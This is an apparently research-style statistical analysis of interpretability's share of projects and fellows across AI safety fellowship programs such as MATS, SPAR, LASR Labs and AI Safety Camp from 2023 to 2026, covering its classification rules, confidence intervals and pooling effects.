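One project is 0.7% of SPAR's spring 2026 catalogue but 20% of a five-project LASR Labs cohort. By the two-question rule, one of LASR Labs' five projects in 2023 and three of its five papers in 2024 were mainly about understanding model internals. AI Safety Camp, an online program in which applicants propose the projects, has a fuller record. Its broad share was 26% of projects in 2025 and 7% to 15% in 2026.

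### LASR Labs in 2023 and 2024

LASR Labs was still called AI Safety Hub Labs in summer 2023, when AI Safety Hub published summaries of all five projects. For summer 2024, LASR Labs lists five papers and posts by title.

| Year | Project or paper | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Deception in LLMs | No | No |
| 2023 | Defining and Mitigating Collusion | No | No |
| 2023 | Understanding CCS | Yes | Yes |
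| 2023 | Comparing reward formalisms in RL | No | No |
| 2023 | The inductive bias of RL-finetuned language models | No | Unclear |
| 2024 | A is for Absorption | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Hidden in Plain Text | No | No |
| 2024 | Evaluating Synthetic Activations | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Characterizing stable regions | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Honesty to Subterfuge | No | No |

Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe to detect whether a sentence is true without using labeled examples. The 2023 team investigated how CCS extracts this information from a model's activations, and found another training objective that produced similar probes. A strict coder might exclude the project because it studied a tool rather than a model, which would reduce the narrow count for 2023 to zero.

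The fifth project from 2023 is harder to classify. The team tested whether a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good outputs) comes to rely on the features that were easiest to extract from it before the training. If the team measured this by probing activations, the project belongs in the broad count. But the summary doesn't mention activations, weights or circuits, and similar projects at SPAR were excluded for that reason. The broad share for 2023 is 20% without this project and 40% with it.

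The 2024 titles are easier to classify. Two of the five papers are about sparse autoencoders, a common tool for sparse coding. A third is about the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The other two are about models colluding through hidden messages and models learning to cheat for reward. Either of those teams could also have studied model internals without mentioning it in the title, so the broad share is at least 60%.

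LASR Labs counts groups for 2023 but papers for 2024. If one team wrote two of the three interpretability papers in 2024, there were only four teams that year, and two of them worked on interpretability.

The share of fellows is probably close to the share of projects in both years, because the teams were nearly the same size. AI Safety Hub names 22 fellows for 2023, in teams of four or five, and four of them (18%) worked on CCS. In 2024 there were five teams of three or four people, so three interpretability teams would have had between 53% and 67% of the fellows.

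The rows for later cohorts are blank for lack of a project list. LASR Labs has published mostly about those cohorts' successful papers. It reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers, and elsewhere it mentions three papers at the main conference that year, so the cohort probably wrote about six. Interpretability's share of the three accepted papers could differ from its share of all the cohort's papers, because reviewers may have preferred some topics to others.

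A list for the winter 2026 LASR Labs cohort gives six supervisors and some of their topics, which include mechanistic interpretability. Three of the six have offered projects on model internals in other programs: Kola Ayonrinde at AI Safety Camp, Stefan Heimersheim at the Pivotal fellowship and David Africa at SPAR. If each supervisor had one project, a guess based on those other projects would be that three of the six were on interpretability. But Africa's SPAR project, on attention patterns, was a borderline case, and any of the three could have supervised something else at LASR Labs.

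### One project out of five

In a cohort of n equally weighted projects, reclassifying one changes the interpretability share by 1/n, which is 20 percentage points for five projects, 10 for ten and about 4 for 27. A disagreement over how to classify one project would hardly change SPAR's share but can double LASR Labs' share, as it does for the fifth project from 2023.

Small changes in who supervises have the same effect. If each of the six supervisors in winter 2026 had one project, replacing one interpretability researcher with someone from another field would have lowered the interpretability share by 17 points, even if LASR Labs did not intend to change its mix. Fellows can't do much to offset this, since they choose from a short list.

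Pooling cohorts makes the figure steadier. Together, 2023 and 2024 have 4 interpretability projects out of 10, or 40%, and recoding one project changes the share by 10 percentage points instead of 20. But the pooled figure doesn't show that the share rose from 20% in 2023 to 60% in 2024.

That increase could easily be luck. If you split the ten projects at random into two cohorts of five, the second cohort would get at least three of the four interpretability projects 26% of the time.

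### What a confidence interval would mean

The five projects from 2023 are the whole cohort, so the 20% has no sampling error and doesn't need a confidence interval, the range usually given with percentages from small samples to allow for chance. The only uncertainty is in how the projects were classified.

An interval makes sense for a different question, namely what share of projects would be on interpretability if LASR Labs kept choosing supervisors and projects the same way for many years. Five projects are weak evidence about that share.

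The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share. With p = 0.2 and n = 5, it gives −15% to 55%, and a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works better for small numbers:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96. For one project out of five, z²/n is about 0.768, so the calculation is:

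(0.2 + 0.384 ± 1.96 × √(0.032 + 0.038)) / 1.768 = (0.584 ± 0.520) / 1.768

With one interpretability project out of five, the interval runs from about 4% to 62%. That result would not have been surprising whether LASR Labs tended over the long run to do almost no interpretability or mostly interpretability. For 2024, with three out of five, the interval is 23% to 88%, which largely overlaps the first. Pooling the two years narrows it only to 17% to 69%.

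The formula also assumes that each project is an independent draw from a process that stays the same. The interval is too narrow if one interpretability supervisor recommends another, and too wide if the organizers deliberately spread the projects across fields. The process may also change over several years, in which case there is no single tendency to estimate.

### AI Safety Camp, where applicants propose the projects

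AI Safety Camp runs online from January to April, and project leads must put in at least ten hours a week. Anyone with an idea and some research experience can apply to lead a project. The camp helps accepted leads turn their ideas into plans, and then each lead picks a team. The organizers welcome research on aligning AI, campaigns to stop or pause its development, and anything else that applicants think would make the world safer from AI.

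The organizers of MATS and LASR Labs can look for a supervisor in a field they want more of. The camp's mix of fields depends more on who offers to lead a project and how many people each lead takes.

AI Safety Camp published summaries of 27 completed projects from its 2025 camp, with the team members' names. It listed five (19%) under the heading "Mech-Interp". Four of those belong in the narrow count, including one that found that punctuation marks play a surprisingly large part in how some language models compute. The fifth tested linear probes as deception detectors, so it belongs only in the broad count.

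Two projects under other headings also belong in the broad count. One compared recordings of human brain activity with the activations of GPT-2, an older language model, partly in the hope of using brain signals to steer models. The other is titled "Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World", but its summary describes a survey of representation engineering. The lead originally proposed to study how a model's safety varies between languages, and the title stayed the same when the work changed.

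The broad count is therefore 7 of 27. Leaving out the brain comparison and the survey would reduce it to 5. Including a project on automating safety research, in which one of three subteams worked on steering vectors, would raise it to 8.

Counting people instead of projects changes the result much more. The teams had 174 places, and one interpretability team had 23 of them.

| | Projects (27) | Team places (174) | Places without the largest team (151) |
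|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 4 (15%) | 44 (25%) | 21 (14%) |
| "Mech-Interp" heading | 5 (19%) | 48 (28%) | 25 (17%) |
| Broad count | 7 (26%) | 60 (34%) | 37 (25%) |

The 23-person team studied networks that work with series of numbers instead of language, on the theory that these would be easier to interpret. That team alone adds about ten percentage points to each share of places. LASR Labs limits the size of its teams, so no single project there could add that much without also changing the share of projects.

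A few names appear on two teams, so there were somewhat fewer than 174 people. The lists also include the project leads, who would count as mentors in most other programs. Excluding one lead per team makes little difference, leaving 43 of 147 places, or 29%, under the "Mech-Interp" heading.

### The 2026 camp

AI Safety Camp published a list of 27 proposed projects for 2026 before the teams formed. Only one clearly belongs in the narrow count. In it, Konstantinos Krampis proposed using AI agents to search thousands of diagrams of a model's internal computations for recurring circuits. Adrians Skapars's proposal, to study when probes fail as monitors and how to make them more robust, belongs only in the broad count.

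Two others are uncertain. Justin Shenk's project would try to detect when a model is planning on long timescales, but it's unclear from the summary whether the evidence would come from activations or text. Jeanice Koorndijk's entry has no summary. The broad count is therefore between 2 and 4 of the 27 (7% to 15%), and the narrow count is 1 or 2 (4% to 7%).

Comparing finished projects with proposals probably doesn't fully explain the decline from 2025. AI Safety Camp's list of proposals for 2025 had four projects under "Mech-Interp", and teams completed all four. Four of the first 23 proposals on that list are missing from the completed projects. They were about lobbying, flattery by AI models, models' untapped abilities and preventing models from learning harmful behavior. If four projects outside interpretability also went unfinished in 2026, interpretability's share would rise slightly,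 from two out of 27 to two out of 23, or 9%.

The camp also took on more campaigning and policy work. The first ten projects on the 2026 list are about public communication, activism, consumer pressure or governance, while the 2025 camp had four under "Stop/Pause AI". If these projects are excluded from both years, the broad share still falls, from 7 of 23 (30%) to between 2 and 4 of 17 (12% to 24%).

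The fall in the camp's share may be better explained by which participants returned. At least nine of the 27 projects for 2026 had a lead who had been on a team in 2025, and none of those leads came from the five "Mech-Interp" teams. Two people from those teams, Ayonrinde and Shivam Raval, went on to supervise at LASR Labs and SPAR in early 2026. If interpretability researchers tend to move to other programs once they have some experience, the camp's share could fall even if the field as a whole stayed the same size, though two people aren't enough to establish that pattern.

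The 2023 and 2024 camps don't yet have a count, but AI Safety Camp published write-ups by the fourteen 2023 teams, and *AISC 2024* summarizes the next year's proposals. A coder could apply the same two questions to both, though the 2024 figure would again be a share of proposals. AI Safety Camp also summarized the work of six teams from what was apparently its 2021 edition. Two of them (33%) worked on interpretability, including one with Lee Sharkey, who later led a MATS stream. With only six teams, each team accounts for 17 percentage points.

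### ERA and Pivotal

ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, seems to have had a very different mix from MATS. Akash commented in 2024 that two-thirds of its fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance. This is the only figure available for that cohort. It describes a plan, doesn't include the number of fellows, and doesn't come from a published ERA count.

If the comment was right, and none of the governance fellows studied model internals, at most a third of the cohort worked on interpretability. The true share was probably well below that, because that third also included the fellows working on every other technical subject. If they split as MATS's fellows did in winter 2023–24, when 44% were in interpretability and Kidd's list had no governance category, about 15% of ERA's fellows worked on interpretability. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a program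 could have a low interpretability share even if its technical fellows were as interested in the subject as those at MATS.

ERA's *2023 Mentors* doesn't provide a better estimate, because it gives biographies and some mentors had interests in several fields. Herbie Bradley's interests, for example, included interpretability, evaluations and AI governance.

Pivotal has a similar gap in its records. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists topics for mentors in Pivotal's seventh cohort, such as mechanistic interpretability for Heimersheim and control evaluations for Tyler Tracy of Redwood Research. Without a list of projects or the number of fellows each mentor took, these topics aren't enough to count interpretability projects or fellows. Heimersheim has also supervised at LASR Labs, so adding up mentor lists from several programs would count some mentors more than once.

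### Why courses are left out

ARENA, a training course in London, teaches interpretability to people who want to do technical AI safety research. Including courses like this would greatly increase the number of people counted as having some interpretability training. But students on a course follow a set curriculum, so the time they spend on a subject mostly reflects what their teachers chose to cover. A fellowship's share measures the proportion of fellows who spent months on a research question in interpretability instead of one in another field.

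ARENA also has no list of research projects by cohort comparable to SPAR's or AI Safety Camp's, so the two-question rule can't be applied to it. Its share would be 100% or zero, depending on whether all or none of its students were counted as interpretability fellows. The MATS count excludes the 20 people who did only the training phase of Nanda's stream in late 2023 for much the same reason. Some course graduates later join a fellowship and are counted then, under the topic they work on.

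## Joining the cohorts into one series and judging the change

The cohorts don't form a single trend. Interpretability's share of MATS fellows fell from 44% in early 2024 to 23% a year later, and the number of interpretability fellows fell from about 28 to 18. At SPAR, interpretability's share of projects fell mainly because the program added many projects on other subjects. But MATS's latest official figure, for winter 2026, is higher than the one before it.

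### The combined table

Each figure in the table has one of three grades. "Official" means the program or its director published the share. "Reconstructed" means the share comes from sorting the items on a dated list. "Rough" means the record gives only titles, leaves out part of the cohort or has no named author. The grade describes where a figure came from, so an official share can still have a vague definition.

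| Program and season | Share | Numerator and denominator | Definition | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first three rounds | – | – | – | – | – |
| MATS, summer 2023 | About 20% | Final projects, number not given | Mechanistic only | MATS retrospective | Official |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 44% | About 28 of 63 fellows | Main research area | Kidd's comment to MATS | Official |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 37% | Talks, number not given | Featured mechanistic | MATS | Official |
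| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 52% | Talks, number not given | Featured any interpretability | MATS | Official |
| MATS, summer 2024 | 33% (narrow 28%) | 13 (narrow 11) of 39 streams | Mentor's field | Kidd's slides | Reconstructed |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 23% | 18 of 77 fellows | Mentor's track | MATS report on mentors | Official |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 15% | 11 of 71 posters | MATS's track | MATS poster list | Official |
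| MATS, summer 2025 | 20% (narrow 8%) | 14 (narrow 6) of 71 posters | Two-question rule | MATS poster list | Reconstructed |
| MATS, winter 2026 | 31% | 17 of 54 posters | MATS's category, with some chain-of-thought work | MATS poster summary | Official |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 23–26% | 8 or 9 of 35 empirical streams | Cluster of similar streams | MATS selection analysis | Rough |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
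| SPAR, spring 2023 | 27–45% | 3 to 5 of 11 projects | Titles | Project list | Rough |
| SPAR, fall 2023 and 2024 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SPAR, spring 2025 | 35–37% | 15 or 16 of 43 finished projects | Titles | Demo Day list | Rough |
| SPAR, fall 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 19% (narrow 7%) | 26 (narrow 10) of 137 offered projects | Two-question rule | SPAR catalogue | Reconstructed |
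| SPAR, fall 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LASR Labs, 2023 | 20–40% | 1 or 2 of 5 projects | Two-question rule, broad | Project summaries | Reconstructed |
| LASR Labs, 2024 | 60% | 3 of 5 papers | Titles | Paper list | Rough |
| LASR Labs, later cohorts | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp, 2023 and 2024 | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | 26% (narrow 15%) | 7 (narrow 4) of 27 finished projects | Two-question rule | Project summaries | Reconstructed |
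| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 7–15% | 2 to 4 of 27 proposed projects | Two-question rule, broad | Proposal list | Reconstructed |
| ERA, 2024 | At most 33% | Not given | Whatever isn't governance | Akash's comment | Rough |
| Pivotal | – | – | – | – | – |

All the official figures come from MATS. No program has a usable figure for 2022, so the series starts in 2023.

The gaps in 2024 matter most, because the share at MATS began to fall that year. SPAR has no figure between spring 2023 and spring 2025, and AI Safety Camp has none before 2025. The only evidence of what other programs were doing in 2024 is the five papers from LASR Labs and the comment about ERA.

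### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison keeps the program, the unit and the definition the same. Six pairs of cohorts come close.

| What the pair compares | Earlier | Later | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, mechanistic interpretability | 20%, summer 2023 | 37%, winter 2023–24 | Projects became talks |
| MATS, share of fellows | 44%, winter 2023–24 | 23%, winter 2024–25 | How MATS sorted the fellows |
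| MATS, posters including chain-of-thought work | At least 23%, summer 2025 | 31%, winter 2026 | The earlier figure is a minimum |
| SPAR, judged by titles | 35%, spring 2025 | 11%, spring 2026 | Finished and offered projects |
| AI Safety Camp, broad count | 26%, 2025 | 7–15%, 2026 | Finished and proposed projects |
| LASR Labs, broad count | 20–40%, 2023 | 60%, 2024 | Summaries and titles |

The two figures for mechanistic interpretability are the only official pair with the same label. Both describe what MATS fellows had produced by the end of the program, and they show a rise of about 17 percentage points. Neel Nanda's stream could account for much of that rise. He had ten fellows that winter. MATS quotes someone he trained in summer 2023, so he already had a stream then, but its size is unknown. Every five additional fellows in his stream would have added about eight points to the winter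 share.

The fall from 44% to 23% is harder to attribute to how fellows were counted. MATS sorted the later cohort by mentor, which would miss anyone who studied model internals under a mentor from another track. In summer 2025, 5 of the 60 posters from outside MATS's interpretability track (8%) belonged in the broad count. At that rate, about 5 of the 59 fellows outside the track in winter 2024–25 would have worked on internals, raising interpretability from 18 to 23 of the 77 fellows, or 30%. To reach 44%, 16 of the 59 would have had to work on internals.

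Judging by the posters, the share then seems to have stopped falling, and may even have recovered. With chain-of-thought work counted in both cohorts, it was at least 23% in summer 2025 and 31% the following winter. The summer figure includes only the five chain-of-thought posters that were easy to identify, so the increase could be smaller than eight points.

Some of the projects that SPAR and AI Safety Camp offered in 2026 may never have started, but probably too few to explain the fall in SPAR's interpretability share. That share would have stayed at 35% only if 94 of SPAR's 137 projects had never started and none of those 94 was recognizably about interpretability.

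LASR Labs is the only program outside MATS with a rise, but it had only five projects or papers in each year.

### Why 52% and 14% don't add up to a decline

Interpretability featured in 52% of MATS talks in early 2024, and 14% of SPAR's spring 2026 projects had the "Mechanistic interpretability" tag. Most of this apparent 38-point fall disappears when the definitions and the range of subjects are more alike.

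| Adjustment | MATS, early 2024 | SPAR, spring 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 14% | 38 points |
| Only mechanistic interpretability at MATS | 37% | 14% | 23 points |
| Also only technical projects at SPAR | 37% | 24% | 13 points |

The last adjustment removes SPAR's projects on governance, policy, biosecurity and other subjects with no technical tag. MATS had almost nothing comparable that winter.

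The remaining 13 points still come from comparing two different programs. MATS's figure counts talks about finished work, including any that merely featured mechanistic interpretability, while SPAR's counts plans by their tags.

The two programs can also differ this much at the same time, without any decline. In winter 2026, MATS classified 31% of its posters as interpretability, including some chain-of-thought work. For the SPAR round that began that season, adding the one remaining chain-of-thought project to the broad count gives 27 of 137 projects, or 20%, which is 11 points lower.

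Interpretability's share may still have fallen between 2024 and 2026, but these two numbers can't show it. Any evidence of a decline has to come from following each program separately.

### Shares and headcounts

The number of interpretability fellows, n, is the share s multiplied by the size of the cohort, N:

n = sN

The 28 interpretability fellows of winter 2023–24 were 44% of a cohort of 63. The same number would be only 29% of the summer 2025 cohort, which MATS's *Summer 2025* puts at 98. Summer 2025 may have had as many as 28 interpretability fellows, because the poster list names 18 in the broad count and leaves out ten members of the cohort, who could all have worked on model internals.

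Cohort sizes often change for reasons unrelated to research topics. For winter 2023–24, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it accept about 18 more people. Without the cut, it would have had about 45 fellows, and at the same 44% share, 20 of them would have worked on interpretability.

The next table applies the formula to the MATS cohorts with enough information. The definitions vary, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

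| Cohort | Fellows (N) | Share (s) | Interpretability fellows (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 44% | 28 |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 33–43% | 30–39 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 23% | 18 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 18–29% | 18–28 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | About 36% | About 31 |

Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2024, the share of MATS fellows working on interpretability probably fell while their number rose. In winter 2024–25, both fell. If MATS had kept the previous winter's 28 interpretability fellows in its cohort of 77, the share would have been 36%. The cohort's growth therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 21-point drop from the previous winter, and the loss of ten interpretability fellows accounts for the other 13.

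The winter 2026 figure is based on the assumption that interpretability posters had more fellows than other posters, as in summer 2025, and it includes some people who studied only written reasoning. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in numbers.

Counting people per cohort also misses changes in how often MATS runs and how long fellows stay. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. If each had 18 interpretability fellows, MATS would train 54 a year, compared with 36 if it ran two cohorts.

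The extension has become longer too. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS accepted 36 fellows for an extension that ran from April 1 to July 19, so a fellow who did both parts spent about 26 weeks on research. The main program now lasts 10 to 12 weeks and the extension 6 to 12 months, for a total of roughly 36 to 64 weeks. MATS could therefore produce more interpretability research now than in early 2024, even if each cohort had fewer interpretability fellows.

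### Adding programs together

Pooling several programs into one figure can produce a decline that didn't happen in any of them. Suppose two programs have 60 fellows each, with interpretability shares of 40% and 15%. Together they have 24 + 9 = 33 interpretability fellows out of 120, or 27.5%.

If the second program then grows to 300 fellows and both shares stay the same, the total is 24 + 45 = 69 out of 360, or 19.2%. The pooled share has dropped by eight points, even though neither program changed its mix and the number of interpretability fellows more than doubled.

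The pooled share can fall even if both programs move toward interpretability. If their shares rose to 45% and 18%, 81 of the 360 fellows (27 + 54) would work on interpretability. That is 22.5%, still below the original 27.5%.

One way to avoid this is to keep each program's weight constant from year to year. With the original equal weights, the pooled share stays at 27.5% when only the second program's size changes, and rises to 31.5% when the interpretability share rises in both programs. Fixed weights show whether programs changed their mix, while actual headcounts are better for describing who was trained in a particular year.

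Because SPAR has grown, its fellows could largely determine the pooled interpretability share. If SPAR had 500 fellows in fall 2026, they would make up 81% of the combined total with MATS's summer cohort of 120.

But SPAR is part-time, and weighting by weekly hours would reduce its share of the total to between 34% and 68%. Headcount is the better measure of how many newcomers have tried interpretability, but hours are more useful for estimating how much research gets done.

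Garg describes each fellowship project as a bet and asks what the bets look like as a whole, so the size of each bet matters. The data include both projects and mentor streams, and one stream may contain several projects, so counting every entry equally would underrepresent a program that lists its streams.

### Fewer streams or more of everything else

The drop at MATS between early 2024 and early 2025 is consistent with a cut in interpretability streams, from 13 in summer 2024 to seven in winter 2024–25, while the total number of streams or mentors hardly changed. MATS had announced that it would rebalance its research, and it accepted interpretability mentors at a lower rate than others, so a shortage of willing mentors is an unlikely explanation.

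Applicants don't seem to have lost interest in interpretability either. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams it covers in summer 2026, almost as many as the 627 who applied to the 13 streams on control and oversight. The interpretability streams put 6.8% of their applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 9.4% for the control and oversight streams.

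These figures are weak measures of what people wanted most, because only about 600 applicants in the empirical track reached that stage, so the groups must overlap heavily. But they suggest that the number of places limited the share working on interpretability more than demand did.

Other areas grew at the same time. Oversight and control went from about 11 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 to 24 a year later, and governance, which Kidd hadn't listed as an area, had eight. A larger cohort made room for some of this growth, but MATS also reduced the number of interpretability places.

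Growth in other projects is a better explanation for the fall in interpretability's share at SPAR, where the number of projects with recognizable interpretability titles stayed the same. Technical projects without such titles rose from about 24 to 65, so the share would have fallen even if SPAR had stayed entirely technical.

Some interpretability mentors may also have moved to programs outside the table. During the winter 2023–24 program, Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running the Astra Fellowship and a program for visiting researchers. Some mentors told MATS that they would otherwise have mentored elsewhere. SPAR lists Uzay Macar, the mentor of two of its spring 2026 interpretability projects, as an Anthropic Fellow, a position in another program. If these programs took on more interpretability fellows as MATS took fewer, the field as a whole might have changed very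 little. This can't be tested because there are no topic counts for these programs.

### Relabeling and a change of aim

Relabeling is when people do the same research under a different name. For example, a project that trains a probe to catch deception might be called "interpretability" one year and "AI control" the next. Researchers may also change their aim, using the same tools to monitor a model instead of to understand it. A broad count that applies one rule to every project should be unaffected by either change, but a narrow count would miss projects whose aim had changed.

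There is good evidence that the aim has changed, including Nanda's pragmatic approach. According to MATS, his summer 2026 fellows might study how to detect deception or stop a model from realizing it is being tested. Arthur Conmy also wanted projects on safety problems, and looks for people who want to make interpretability useful.

Both men work at Google DeepMind, so their streams may not represent the field. Lee Sharkey and the Alignment Research Center were still offering to supervise attempts to explain how networks work. But the two men's approach was common enough for Arb Research to give it an entry in its 2025 review, which describes researchers applying lightweight tools, such as probes and steering, to specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model.

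SPAR's spring 2026 projects look similar. Of the 26 in the broad count, 16 use internals mainly as a tool or have an unclear aim. About 13 of those 16 are meant to detect bad behavior, find hidden reasoning or make a model easier to monitor. For instance, Sriram Balasubramanian of the University of Maryland proposed AI agents that read a model's circuits and raise an alarm when they find signs of unsafe behavior. Mechanistic interpretability often studies circuits, but this project uses them for monitoring. The rest try to change how a model behaves. Niels Warncke of the Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, wanted to fine-tune only certain parts of a model to control what it learns.

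If more researchers now use internals as a tool, the narrow count should be a smaller part of the broad count in recent records.

| Record | Narrow count | Broad count | Narrow as a share of broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS papers, winter 2023–24 | 9 | 11 | 82% |
| MATS papers, summer 2024 | 15 | 19 | 79% |
| AI Safety Camp projects, 2025 | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| MATS posters, summer 2025 | 6 | 14 | 43% |
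| SPAR projects, spring 2026 | 10 | 26 | 38% |

The drop is large, but the type of record also changes. The 2024 counts use abstracts, which usually explain what a paper is for. Most of the later counts use descriptions of a sentence or two, and any project with an unclear aim goes only in the broad count. More generous readings would raise the narrow count to 9 of 14 for the MATS posters (64%) and 14 of 26 for SPAR (54%). Those shares are still well below the 2024 shares, so at least part of the change is probably real.

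Relabeling seems to have had a smaller effect. At SPAR, 11 of the 16 projects that belong only in the broad count still have an interpretability tag. At MATS in summer 2025, using the broad count instead of MATS's own track raises interpretability's share of the posters only from 15% to 20%.

Relabeling can also hide a decline, and MATS's wider category for winter 2026 may have hidden one. The earlier drop at MATS is so large that relabeling could explain it only if misplaced fellows were about three times as common in winter 2024–25 as misplaced posters were in summer 2025.

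The next few years will be harder to interpret. Arb Research already divides work on model internals among several parts of its review. It lists tools for automatically describing neurons beside debate and other ways of using AI to supervise AI, and puts the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic explanations under theory. Its entry on lie detectors includes some that use activations and some that use only text. A program that organized its topics this way could list few fellows under "interpretability" even if many worked on internals.

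### The wider field

The most useful comparison is with Silva and Oduro's conference papers, whose topic and method labels correspond roughly to the narrow and broad counts. Nearly all of these papers are presumably technical, so the best match at SPAR is the 80 technical projects with no governance tag in its spring 2026 catalogue.

| | Conference safety papers | SPAR's technical projects |
|---|---|---|
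| Interpretability as the main aim or topic | 34.9% | 12.5% |
| Any work on internals | 37.6% | 32.5% |

SPAR's technical projects were close to the wider field on the broad measure. A much smaller share of them aimed mainly to understand a model, although the short descriptions probably exaggerate this difference. The comparison also uses several years of papers but only one round of the catalogue.

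The trend in papers resembles SPAR's. Interpretability's share of safety papers had fallen to 33% by 2025, even though the number of interpretability papers kept growing, because other safety research grew faster.

That makes it less likely that a falling share at fellowships results only from their own choices, but it can't show whether fellowships followed the field or helped change it. Many of the papers from 2025 must have begun as projects in 2024, so it's better to compare them with the MATS cohorts from 2024 and the following winter. Interpretability's share of those cohorts ranged from 23% to 44%, and its share of the papers was 33%.

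Counts of researchers are less helpful because people disagree about whom to include in the total. In 2024, MATS estimated that the whole technical AI safety field had about 500 people. In its 2025 review, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents were working on "iterative alignment" alone, which means adjusting models by training them on feedback about their outputs. Most of those people work on the post-training teams of AI companies, and MATS may not have counted them as safety researchers.

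If 150 people in a field of 500 work on interpretability, their share is 30%. Counting 500 more people from post-training teams would cut the share to 15% without anyone changing jobs. Arb Research also leaves out policy, misuse and security, which are a large part of SPAR's catalogue. The difference between its estimates and a fellowship's share would mostly reflect these choices about whom to include.
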